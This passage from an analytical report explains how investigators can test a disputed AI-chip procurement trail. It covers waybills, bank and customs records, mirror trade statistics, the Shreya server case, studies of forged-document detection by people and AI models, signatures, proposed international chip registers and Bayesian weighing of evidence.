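The check digit in an air waybill number can expose a careless forger, but anyone can look up the rule and do the division, or copy a number from a real shipment. A valid number is therefore extremely weak evidence that a waybill is genuine. An invalid number is stronger evidence of forgery, though a clerk may have mistyped a real one. If three out of five waybills in a trail fail, typing errors are an unlikely explanation, but the investigator should still check the airline's own copies before calling any of them forged.

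### Following the payment

The accuser's invoice is for $30 million, so somebody should have paid about that much. Dollar payments between companies in different countries usually pass through a bank in the United States, which keeps a record that neither company wrote. Outsiders can't demand that record, but either company can authorise its own bank to release its statements, and prosecutors can usually obtain those statements without the company's permission.

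The bank records may not show a single payment of $30 million, because buyers pay deposits and instalments, and companies that often trade with each other may set one debt against another and transfer only the difference. The money may also come from somebody not named in the papers, as in the ALX case. An investigator should look for sums that add up to $30 million over several months, then check later records for a refund like the one that ended the first Thai order.

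Payment records for a letter of credit need particular care because they do not prove that the goods were shipped. The buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once it receives specified papers, such as an invoice and a waybill. It checks the papers but does not inspect the goods. If somebody presented convincing papers for servers that nobody shipped, the bank might pay in good faith and record a genuine payment.

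A missing payment is more informative when the seller's records are complete. If the seller discloses all its accounts for the year and the $30 million does not appear under any name, the sale probably did not happen on the terms in the invoice. The absence means little if the seller releases only one of six accounts, because the payment could be in another.

### Checking the companies

Company registers are usually the cheapest place to start. They can show whether the buyer existed on the date of the order, who its directors were and what its stated business was. An order signed in March by a company that registered in May is very hard to explain innocently, unless the founders signed it before registration was complete.

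In many countries, the officials who keep company registers record what companies tell them without checking much of it, so a registered owner may be acting for somebody else. A fabricator can also copy a real company's number, address and directors from the register onto an invoice. Correct company details, like a valid waybill number, are therefore weak evidence that a document is genuine.

Shared addresses and directors are useful leads but need follow-up, because hundreds of unconnected companies can use the same formation agent's office. The evidence of a connection is stronger if two firms share working premises, or if their phone numbers, websites and staff also overlap.

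### Mirror statistics

Most governments publish monthly trade totals even when they keep individual customs declarations secret. One country's recorded exports should roughly equal its partner's recorded imports of the same goods, and comparing the two is called mirror statistics.

Suppose the United States records $500 million worth of server exports to Malaysia in March, and Malaysia records $479 million worth of server imports from the United States. Timing and valuation can explain the $21 million gap, which could be mistaken for missing servers. If $30 million worth left on 31 March and landed in April, only $470 million worth arrived in March. If Malaysia's figures include freight and insurance, and those charges add 2%, they partly offset the effect of the late arrivals and bring the total to about $479 million.

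| Cause of the gap | How it works | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Freight cost | The US figure leaves out transport beyond the American airport; most countries' import figures include it | See whether the gap is a small, steady percentage |
| Timing | Goods leave in one month and arrive in the next | Look for an opposite gap the following month |
| Re-export | Goods stop in a third country, and each government credits a different partner | Add the third country's figures |
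| Classification | The two customs services put the same machine under different codes | Compare neighbouring codes |
| Billing | The invoice goes to one country and the crates to another | Compare waybills instead of invoices |
| Resale on the way | The US value is the exporter's price to its foreign buyer, who may sell at a higher price before import | Compare quantities instead of values |

Re-exports make the destinations in US export records harder to interpret. Exporters are supposed to report the final destination if they know it, and otherwise the last country they know of. The Census Bureau tells them to take special care before naming any of eight places, including Singapore, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, because US goods often pass through them on their way elsewhere. Two exporters may ship identical servers on the same plane, and one may report the destination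 as Singapore while the other, who knows more about the final destination, reports Malaysia.

Epoch AI found that Malaysia's and China's figures for the server trade between them differ by a factor of more than six. Freight charges cannot explain the gap, but re-exports and differences in classification might, so it is only moderate evidence of smuggling. It would help to compare the two countries' figures for goods that nobody smuggles, such as office printers. If those also differ by a factor of six, the server gap is much weaker evidence of smuggling.

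Mirror statistics are poor at detecting invented purchases. A purchase that never happened adds nothing to the exporting or importing country's total, so the figures will agree about as well as they did before. They can still limit how large a openly declared shipment could have been. If Malaysia recorded only $12 million of server imports from the United States in March and April, a $30 million shipment cannot have entered openly as servers in those months. The accuser would have to argue that somebody declared the machines as something else, and would need evidence for that.

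### Why a tariff code rarely identifies a chip

Customs services sort goods by numerical codes. Countries share the first six digits and add their own after that, so records from two countries can usually be compared only on those six. AI servers often fall under 847150, which covers the processing units of computers in general, so a machine with eight H100s can have the same code as an ordinary office server.

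The ten-digit codes on US export filings are more specific, but the Census Bureau only asks for enough description to confirm the code, unless a licence or an exception requires more. The filing may also give an export-control number, which is more useful than the tariff code because it separates restricted goods from unrestricted ones, but one number can still cover many models.

The declared price sometimes narrows down what was shipped. A declaration for 100 units at $300,000 each is unlikely to be for office servers. But a buyer may understate the value to pay less duty, and an expensive machine could contain chips from Nvidia, AMD or another company. To identify the model, an investigator needs a product name in the description, a packing list or the serial numbers.

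### Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales

The country Nvidia bills can differ from the country it ships to. In the fiscal year to January 2025, it billed $23.7 billion to Singapore, or 18.1% of its revenue, according to Voronoi (2025), a data-visualisation site. Shipments to Singapore were under 2% of revenue, or less than about $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion worth of goods billed there went elsewhere. Anyone who expected to find all $23.7 billion in Singapore's import figures could mistake the gap for a large fraud.

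Singapore's share of Nvidia's billings was similar in the following quarters. It reached 22% in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's report, quoted by the technology news site Wccftech. The site adds that the Singapore figure includes gaming products, because several graphics-card brands have operations in the region, so it does not measure billings for AI chips alone.

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and recalculated earlier years. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* (2026) lists $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025 revenue from customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China. That figure includes Singapore, so Singapore's share of that year's revenue cannot be more than 3.3%.

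The clearest comparison is for the quarter to April 2025, using billing figures from Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region (Q1 2015–Q1 2025)* (2025) and headquarters figures from NVIDIA.

| Place | By billing address, $ billion | By customer's headquarters, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.7 | 25.7 |
| Singapore | 9.0 | Included in "other" |
| Taiwan | 7.2 | 7.6 |
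| China | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Other | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Both columns cover the same sales, but the new method assigns about $5 billion more of them to the United States. This fits Nvidia's explanation about centralised invoicing.

China's total also rose, by $4.2 billion. The table doesn't support an accusation that this increase reflects hidden sales to China. A company with headquarters in China can receive invoices in Singapore and install the goods in Malaysia. Nvidia could also still sell some chips to China, and it shipped $4.6 billion of Hopper data-centre products there that quarter. The rise makes Singapore invoices a reasonable place to look for Chinese buyers, but it doesn't show which of those buyers, if any, received restricted chips.

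A customer's headquarters may also be in a different place from the delivery address. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Many of those Taiwanese customers presumably build servers for other companies.

### AI servers from a Mumbai drug company

Commercial trade data can be far more specific than national totals. Bloomberg's *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava et al., 2024) used data from two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD, to trace advanced servers from India to Russia.

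The exporter, a pharmaceutical company called Shreya Life Sciences, sent Russia 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers worth $300 million between April and August 2024, according to the full report carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024). The United States and the European Union restrict these servers, but India does not apply their sanctions, and the reporters describe the exports as perfectly legal there.

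The reporters could not have found the story from the tariff code, 847150, alone. They also had the model name for all 1,111 servers and detailed specifications for 998 of them, which had H100s. At eight chips each, those 998 servers would hold 7,984 H100s. The chips in the other 113 are less certain, because Dell sells the same model with either Nvidia or AMD chips. At the average price of $260,000, the 1,111 servers would cost about $289 million, which is reasonably close to the reported total.

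Shipping documents for at least 834 of the servers listed Malaysia as their country of origin. Indian records showed 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia between March and August. The difference of 296 between imports and exports does not establish how many servers stayed in India, because the two figures cover periods that differ by a month and some of the exported servers may have come from elsewhere.

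The customs data has a bigger gap between import and export. A Dell subsidiary in India ordered the Malaysian servers from another Dell subsidiary in Singapore, and Shreya then exported the same model. Whatever happened in between was a sale inside India, so it left no customs record. Dell's invoices would show who bought the servers, and serial numbers would show whether Shreya exported the same ones.

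According to company records, Main Chain, one of the Russian importers, was registered in January 2023. Its director had previously run two travel companies, each with declared capital of 10,000 roubles, and both had since been liquidated. Hayers Infotech, another Indian exporter to Main Chain, was registered at Shreya's address. Reporters who visited the building found a Hayers plaque on the top floor, so the link did not rest on registration records alone. Together, Shreya and Hayers had exported $434 million worth of high-tech goods to Russia since February 2022.

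The reporters also found that Shreya owed most of its debt to Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that finances the defence industry. The debt gives Shreya a plausible reason to do business with Russia, but the bank made the loans between 2011 and 2013, so they are not payments for servers. The importers listed in the data are two trading companies, which leaves the question of government control open.

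Shreya did not respond to repeated requests for comment. Dell said it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and would cut off partners who broke its rules. Nvidia and AMD said they work with partners to ensure compliance. An Indian official said the country's exports complied with its laws and international obligations. None of those who replied disputed that the servers had gone to Russia. Dell's statement is consistent with the data because the exporter was Shreya.

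Within days, on 30 October, the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya. Its reasons, quoted in *OFAC FAQ 1198* (2024), were that the company had sent Russia hundreds of shipments since 2023, including advanced AI servers, worth "tens of millions of dollars". Deccan Herald reports that a US official described the sanctions as a signal that Washington would act against Indian companies if talks made no progress. India replied that the 21 sanctioned Indian entities had not broken Indian law, according to The Wire. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still listed Shreya at the end of 2025.

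The Treasury's figure supports the main finding, but it covers a longer period than Bloomberg's and is less than a third as large. The Treasury may have counted only shipments it had confirmed, or the commercial data may have overstated the value. The two sources therefore agree more closely on whether servers went to Russia than on how many did. A state accused of exceeding a cap on chips would have good reason to emphasize the uncertainty about quantity.

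Commercial trade data are useful partly because nobody creates them to support an accusation. But both data firms may draw on the same customs declarations, in which case their agreement adds little. A forger can also copy real details from the data, as from public tenders.

### When a party to the dispute runs customs

The India case was relatively easy because the data were already in private hands and India did not contest them. In a dispute over chips, the accusing or accused government may hold the decisive record.

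If the US government accuses the ministry, the rules allow the commerce secretary to publish one export filing and keep every other filing secret. The published filing might be genuine but cancelled by a later entry that stays secret. The accused state cannot get the official copy from the exporter, who is not allowed to share it.

The accused state can still test the filing against records outside the United States. The filing's transaction number should be on the waybill, and the airline and the forwarder in Kuala Lumpur should have kept copies since March. If Washington had created the filing months later, its number would not be on those copies. The accused state could also ask for all the filings for that seller and route over several months, with other customers' names removed, so that Washington could not pick the one that suited it. Commercial secrecy is a real concern, so a refusal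 would not show that the filing was false, but it would give outsiders less reason to rely on the filing.

If the accused state runs the customs service at the destination, its report that no servers arrived is weak evidence, like Niger's denial of the uranium sale. The state could delete an entry or decline to search, and an importer working for the ministry might never have filed a declaration. The investigator should give more weight to evidence from the airline, the airports where the crates changed planes and the governments of the transit countries, though these can have interests of their own. Malaysia, for example, did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the servers that went to India, and a country that profits from transit trade may not want to disclose what passes through.

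Altering a record convincingly is harder than withholding it. A customs service that deletes a $30 million import also has to change its monthly total, the duty it collected and the importer's own file. Trade-data firms and statistical agencies may have copies of the figures from before the accusation, and an investigator can compare these with the current ones. Governments routinely revise trade statistics, so a small change isn't evidence of tampering, but a drop of exactly $30 million in the month of the alleged import would need an explanation.

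A government can add false customs entries as well as remove real ones. A neighbouring state that wanted to frame the ministry could have its customs service log an import that never took place, giving the accuser an official record to cite. Unless other parties cooperated, the entry would have no matching payment, no cargo weight in the airline's records and no record of departure from the country of origin.

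If a state-owned airline flies the chips directly between two allied countries and a state bank handles the payment, every record of the shipment may be held by someone with a stake in the dispute. Matching records will not settle whether the chips were diverted in such a case, and the investigator will have to find the chips themselves.

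## Experiments on making and detecting forged documents

If one side of a dispute controls the airline, the customs service and the bank, people will look for signs of forgery in the documents themselves. Researchers have tested how well people and software detect forgeries, mostly with receipts, bank statements and identity photos. These tests don't help with an authentic document that contains a lie, such as an order from a property firm buying chips for somebody else.

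### What people notice

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, simulated a forger who has genuine documents. They started with 47 bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar records belonging to one of the researchers. AI agents replaced the names, addresses and identifying numbers to produce 134 forged PDFs for three invented loan applicants, but left the amounts, dates and layouts unchanged. Three experienced loan reviewers then each checked one applicant's documents without knowing they had been altered.

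Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 verdicts (10.6%) included a concern about something the editing had changed, and all 14 involved identifying numbers that did not match or link up. In several verdicts, a reviewer also complained that the transactions or background looked edited, but these looked the same in the genuine statements.

Reviewers noticed conflicting numbers in 9 of 23 verdicts when both numbers were in the same file, but in 5 of 78 when they were in different files. Someone who reads a procurement trail one document at a time would probably miss the same kind of mistake, which is a good reason to compare invoices, packing lists and waybills line by line.

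Three reviewers are too few to show how often professionals miss forgeries. They earned $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows at most about four minutes per file. Every file they checked had been altered, so the experiment could not measure how often they would have suspected a genuine file.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public a mix of real and AI-generated photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. The participants judged 51.3% of the real receipts to be AI-generated and missed 29.1% of the AI-generated ones.

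These participants knew that some images might be fake, whereas the loan reviewers, who cleared 115 of their 132 files, had no warning. The warning may explain part of the difference in results, although the people and the documents also differed. Anyone who examines a disputed procurement trail already knows it might be fake, and may be too ready to reject a genuine invoice.

### What software catches

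In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave five general-purpose AI models 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 real ones. Thirty people also rated how realistic the receipts looked, and the researchers counted a rating of three or less out of five as "fake".

| Judge | AI-generated receipts caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
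| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| People, from their ratings | 77.0% | 12.0% |

Grok 4 caught all but one of the fakes, but only by labeling almost everything fake, which shows why a detection rate is useful only alongside the false-alarm rate.

The best models did well largely because they checked the sums. The image generator drew digits without calculating, and Claude reported a wrong total in 97.2% of the AI-generated receipts. A person making a false invoice with a spreadsheet would not have this problem. For example, the arithmetic in English's purchase order for 232 servers was exact, although no servers arrived.

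Zhang and colleagues estimated what would happen if forgers corrected their arithmetic. Claude's F1, a score out of 1 that combines missed fakes and false alarms, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, because the fakes still had other faults, such as placeholder addresses. A forger could avoid that fault by copying a real supplier's address. The fakes were also all PNG files and the real receipts all JPEGs, so some models may have responded to traces of compression.

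The receipt and loan studies both have authors connected with Scam.ai, which sells detection tools and benefits if people think they need them. Tan and colleagues, who work at universities in Montreal, also found that people did badly.

### Newer image generators

The receipts in that test came from GPT-Image-1, and OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people correctly identified documents altered with GPT-Image-2 only 50.1% of the time, roughly chance.

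Detection rates for the four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested also varied widely by generator. On average, the models caught 97.6% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They never flagged a real photograph, so every image they called fake was fake. But a model's failure to flag an image was almost no evidence that it was real if the forger might have used a strong generator.

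Specialised detectors have trouble with documents too. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, used AI to generate versions of 545 photographed documents and of the same number of ordinary photographs. They adjusted six detectors so that each passed 95% of the real images. The best one caught 73% of the fake photographs but only 59% of the fake documents.

In a larger test, half of the documents were real, so guessing would have scored 50%. On documents from GPT-Image-2, nine existing detectors scored between 47% and 74%. A detector that the researchers had trained on documents did better, scoring 84%, but it scored only about 61% on documents from Google's Nano-Banana-2. An investigator who doesn't know which generator a forger used cannot tell which of those scores applies.

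Some results are more optimistic. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), which introduces a new detector, reports 95.77% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, though that test was not specifically about documents. In January 2026, Vinogradov's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* found that public image generators could imitate the look of an identity document but not its forensic details. That finding predates GPT-Image-2, and it is less reassuring about invoices, which rarely have the security features of a passport.

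Existing detectors did worst on documents that began as computer files, as most invoices do. One of them, DDA, scored 23.9% on such files after another AI model had edited them. To score that low, it must have wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine files, even if it missed every edited one.

### After printing and scanning

Printing an invoice and scanning it again replaces the original pixels with marks from the printer and scanner. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, measured how this process affects detectors of "morphs", passport photos that blend two people's faces. They printed and scanned 5,687 photos and ran eight detectors on the images before and after.

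They compared equal error rates. This is the error rate when a detector is adjusted to miss fakes as often as it flags real photos, and guessing gives 50%. The average rose from 11% on the original files to 42% on the scans. One detector went from 5% to 78%, worse than guessing, which means it tended to rate real photos as more suspicious than fakes. Scanning at a higher resolution hardly helped the detectors.

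None of the eight detectors was trained on scanned images, and earlier work found that such training makes detectors more robust. Scanning may also reduce accuracy less, or more, on invoices than on faces. Still, a detector's score on original files doesn't show how well it will work on scans, which takes a separate test.

### One false alarm in twenty

In the test of photographed documents, the best detector caught 59% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers. At those rates, an investigator checking a folder of 1,000 trade papers, ten of them forged, would catch about six forgeries and wrongly flag about 50 genuine papers.

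| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Genuine | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

Only 6 of the 56 flagged papers, about 11%, are forged. If the investigator announced that software had found 56 forgeries, he would be wrong about 50 of them and would have missed four actual forgeries.

Catching more fakes would barely raise the share of flagged papers that are forged. A detector that caught all ten fakes at the same false-alarm rate would flag 60 papers, 50 of them genuine. If the investigator instead cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and still caught six fakes, he would flag about 11 papers, more than half of them forged.

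The result also depends on how many of the papers are forged. If 500 of the 1,000 were forged, the original detector would flag about 295 of them and 25 genuine ones, so about 92% of the flagged papers would be forged. An investigator rarely knows the proportion of forgeries in advance, because that is what the two sides are arguing about.

False alarms are a problem even for small trails. If all 20 documents in a trail are genuine and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An accused state could run the detector, publish the flagged document and call the whole trail a forgery. In practice the errors may not be independent, since 20 invoices from the same template might all pass or all fail.

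A flag is more useful for deciding which documents to check with the seller or the airline first. Running a second AI model adds less than it seems to, because the four models in the Montreal study tended to make the same mistakes. The human participants were often wrong, but their mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', so a person's opinion would add more.

### Handwriting and disputed signatures

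The person named on an end-user certificate may deny having signed it. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports what was then the largest test of professional handwriting examiners. Eighty-six examiners compared samples, mostly about half a page long, and judged whether the same person wrote both. They could answer definitely or probably yes, definitely or probably no, or that they could not tell.

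When two different people had written the samples, examiners wrongly reported a definite match 3.1% of the time. When one person had written both, they wrongly ruled that person out 1.1% of the time. Counting "probably" answers as well raises these error rates to 7.9% and 3.2%.

Kukucka objected to counting "cannot tell" answers in the total in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (December 2022). Leaving them out raises the error rate from 3.1% to 3.6%, and also counting "probably" answers as errors raises it to about 9%. Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners use "probably" deliberately, to tell a court that the evidence is weaker. Both positions are reasonable, so anyone quoting an error rate should say which answers it covers.

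In one handwriting study, examiners reported a definite match for 54% of same-writer pairs, about 17 times as often as for pairs by different writers. A definite match would therefore be strong evidence of who wrote a half-page handwritten letter. The same figure can't be applied to a signature on a certificate, because the study included no signatures and nobody in it was trying to imitate anyone. Errors were more common when two people's writing was naturally alike, and the rate of false definite matches was 8.7% for ten pairs of twins.

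An examiner's confidence is a poor safeguard against error. Most of the false matches came from comparisons that examiners had rated as easy. Eight of the 86 examiners made more than half of the false matches, and examiners with less formal training gave more definite answers, both right and wrong. A party that relies on an examiner should therefore disclose the examiner's training and have a second examiner repeat the comparison without knowing the first one's answer.

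A supposed signer may misjudge whether a signature is genuine. In *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, 100 people judged whether electronic copies of their signatures were genuine. They were right 57.6% of the time on average and failed to recognise 241 of 550 genuine signatures, so an honest official could disown a certificate he had signed.

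Even a correct match proves little about a scanned certificate, because a real signature can appear on a page that its owner never saw.

### Copies and genuine samples in a real dispute

The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "Reality Gap" for the difference between the benchmark scores of identity-document forgery detectors and their performance in real use. The gap is probably wider for a disputed procurement trail. A leaked invoice may reach the investigator as a photograph of a screen or a scan of a printout, without the original file's history. The forger may have genuine invoices from the same seller, as the loan experiment simulated, and may not have used AI at all, in which case a detector that looks for traces of AI generation would miss the forgery.

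Real investigators also have advantages that the participants in these experiments lacked. The loan reviewers could not call the bank, and nobody judging the receipts could ask the shop for its copy. In a dispute over chips, the investigator can ask the seller for its copy of the document and for undisputed invoices to compare. Real forgers can also be careless, as the wrong weekday in the Niger papers showed.

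### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a value computed from a file, unlike a picture of someone's handwriting. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing one digit of a price changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. A certificate from a body that verified the signer's identity links the public key to a name.

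A valid digital signature shows that someone with the named signer's key signed the document and that the text has not changed since. Someone may have stolen the key, but a forger without it cannot produce a valid signature, even on a document with a convincing letterhead.

A digital signature doesn't show that the text is true. Company-1's executives could have digitally signed the papers that falsely named their company as the end user, and every signature check would have succeeded. The signature on an order also stays valid after the buyer cancels the purchase.

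Dates need separate proof, because the time in a signature may come from the signer's own computer. A time stamp from an outside service shows that the file existed by the stamped time. This would help against invented histories like the "compliance back-story" in the Houston case, since nobody could obtain a genuine time stamp from before the goods were detained for a file created afterward.

A printout or screenshot of a digitally signed file doesn't keep the signature, so the investigator needs the original file to check it. An unsigned printout is not suspicious in itself.

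### How far trade documents have gone electronic

Most bills of lading, the carrier's documents for sea cargo, are still on paper. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *DCSA State of the Industry Report Underscores Digitalization Benefits* quotes the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), an industry body, as saying that electronic bills had reached 5%, up from 1.2% in 2021. Global Trade Review's *Half of firms eBL-ready but bank adoption lags, survey finds* reports the figure as nearly 5% of container trade in the first half of 2024. Identigate's *Why Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption Is Stuck at 11%* (2026), also citing DCSA, gives 11% for 2025. Nine carriers have promised to use only electronic bills by 2030.

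Company surveys give much higher numbers because they count any firm that uses electronic bills at all. In 2024, 41.7% of firms surveyed used both paper and electronic bills, according to AJOT's *FIT Alliance's 2024 eBL survey shows steady rise*. Someone who mistook that for the share of shipments would expect an electronic record for more than 40% of cargo.

Adoption of electronic bills of lading has been slow partly because everyone handling a bill had to join the same platform, and there are more than a dozen. DCSA's *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust* (2026) reports that the first live transaction between two platforms took place in May 2025, and that five providers adopted a common standard in June 2026. Identigate, which has a commercial interest in digital identity, argues that the remaining obstacle is proving the identities of shippers, carriers and banks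 across borders. This also matters for chip disputes, because a front company can hold a valid account.

An electronic bill gives an investigator another record to check, since the platform can keep its own log of who issued and held it. But a genuine electronic bill for 100 servers could still accompany 100 replicas, just as a paper one could. The adoption figures also leave out air waybills, which are more relevant for chips sent by air. About nine in ten sea bills were still on paper in 2025, so the lack of an electronic one is not a sign of forgery.

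## Proposed chip registers and how to weigh a disputed trail

Nobody keeps a central list of the world's AI chips and their owners. With such a list, an investigator could start on a dispute by comparing the chips a state declared with the chips it has, instead of piecing the answer together from sellers, airlines and banks. Three proposals for AI agreements include some kind of register or declaration, but they were designed mainly to catch states that hide chips rather than rivals that invent purchases.

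### Who would hold the register

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments that distrust each other to check each other's AI work. Data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they own and where they keep them, and inspectors would look for a random sample. The researchers think a register could be running within a year. Finding the chips already sold would be hard because there are millions. New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

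*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to be capable of detecting violations on its own. Three are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national agencies. Owners of large clusters would declare them to a "Verifier", which could be a government or a third party. A register of individual chips is optional in this scheme, though it would help. Inspectors could also trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

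The most detailed version is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give the register to a new Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee that body. Each party would have 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, with its location and any serial numbers, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval.

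A chip register would help with the hypothetical case of the 800 chips allegedly diverted from a Malaysian data-centre company to a foreign defence ministry. It would show whether the Technical Body had approved a transfer. If the chips had moved secretly, the company's entry would be wrong, and inspectors could check it by counting the machines.

The register would also be very useful to a forger. Under the draft, the Technical Body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Both governments would then hold the serial numbers and addresses of the registered chips, and an intelligence service in either country could fabricate a trail in which every serial number is real.

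An accuser could also allege that the ministry's chips were never on the register. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s to China already, so there would be plenty of unlisted chips. Satellite images wouldn't settle a claim about 800 of them. The draft rates them as very useful for finding 10,000 chips, somewhat useful for 1,000 and no use for 100. For a cluster of this size, inspectors would rely more on sales records, informants, black-market monitoring and visits, and people can forge or stage most of these kinds of evidence.

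### What could start an inquiry

All three proposals accept intelligence from national agencies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that third parties would find this harder to verify. They suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could still trust the United States and China to catch each other breaking an agreement, because each would want to. That argument is reasonable for real violations, but a rival with a strong interest in finding violations may also have an interest in inventing one, and the third country would have trouble telling a real violation from an invented one.

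Their suggestion for deciding whether a government is behind a company's violation has a similar weakness. A government should notice violations on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. But if somebody fabricated the trail, an innocent government would have had nothing to report, and its silence would look like guilt. Investigators should establish that the chips arrived before they infer anything from that silence.

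The draft treaty would allow a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site based on "credible information", a term it does not define. The accused state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. It could object to particular inspectors, and it would face no more than 20 such visits a year, which limits how much a rival could use them to harass it.

However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own data centres. Other countries would have no veto. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

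The draft is much more permissive about "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes. A party could take them without the Council's prior approval if it had "credible evidence" that someone was working towards superintelligence. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an American cyberattack on it. Scher and colleagues call such actions a last resort and would have the Council review each one afterwards, but this would do little for a state whose building had been destroyed.

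Even a genuine procurement trail shouldn't meet that test alone, because invoices show that somebody bought chips, while the test concerns how the chips are being used.

The draft does not penalise a state for a knowingly false accusation. A party can complain about misuse of Protective Actions, and whistleblowers are protected only if they act in good faith. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes a little further: its council considers whether the accuser abused the right to an inspection and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost. Copying that rule would be sensible, but it would rarely apply because it is hard to prove that a state knew its papers were false. Qatar, for example, may well have believed its papers were genuine. Requiring the accuser to hand over the original files with the accusation would probably do more good.

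Secrecy would hinder such a duty. Scher and colleagues cite the "third party rule" as a model for keeping secrets. It bars an agency from passing on shared intelligence without permission from the agency that supplied it. The rule would also let an accuser start an inquiry with papers that the accused never sees, as happened to Iran.

| Proposal | Who holds the register | What could start an inquiry | Protection against a false accusation |
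|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | A central regulator | Failed inspections, intelligence, whistleblowers | Enforcement is outside the survey's scope |
| Baker and colleagues | Left open; a register is optional | Any of the six layers | Gradual responses to ambiguous findings |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition Technical Body | "Credible information" from a party or a whistleblower | Agreed inspectors, a yearly limit and later review; no penalty for lying |

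### From 10% to 63%, or to 3%

Anyone weighing a disputed trail has to decide how far each piece of evidence should change their mind, and probability gives a way to do this. The figures in the example below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often accusations of chip diversion are true.

The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if the accusation is true divided by its probability if the accusation is false. A ratio of 3 supports the accusation, a ratio of 0.1 counts heavily against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

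Suppose that before anyone sees the papers, there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the ministry obtained the 800 chips. The accuser then produces orders, invoices and a waybill, and the investigator judges that papers this good are three times as likely to turn up if the accusation is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

Next the investigator asks the manufacturer about the serial numbers. If it confirms the sales, and a confirmation is five times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, the odds become 15 to 9, a probability of about 63%. If it says it never issued those numbers, and that answer is a tenth as likely if the accusation is true, the odds become 0.3 to 9, or about 3%.

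It may be easier to picture 1,000 accusations, of which 100 are true.

| Stage | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accusations | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those with papers this good | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Of these, manufacturer confirms the sales | 30 | 18 | About 63% |
| Of these, manufacturer never issued the numbers | 3 | 90 | About 3% |
| Of these, manufacturer gives no clear answer | 27 | 72 | About 27% |

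The bottom three rows add up to the row above them, so if a confirmation would raise the probability, some other answer must lower it. An accuser who treats "yes", "no" and "no comment" from Nvidia as equally good support is wrong about at least one of them.

The starting figure matters a great deal, and people will disagree about it. Someone who thinks the ministry has tried to buy chips before might start at 30%, while someone who knows the accuser has lied before might start at 1%.

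| Starting probability | After the papers | If the manufacturer confirms | If the numbers never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 63% | 3% |
| 30% | 56% | 87% | 11% |

A sceptic and a believer can therefore agree on every piece of evidence and still end up at 13% and 87%. This is a reason to write down the starting figure, and the reasons for it, before opening the folder. Otherwise an assessor may count the papers twice, first by letting them raise the starting figure and then as evidence against the ministry.

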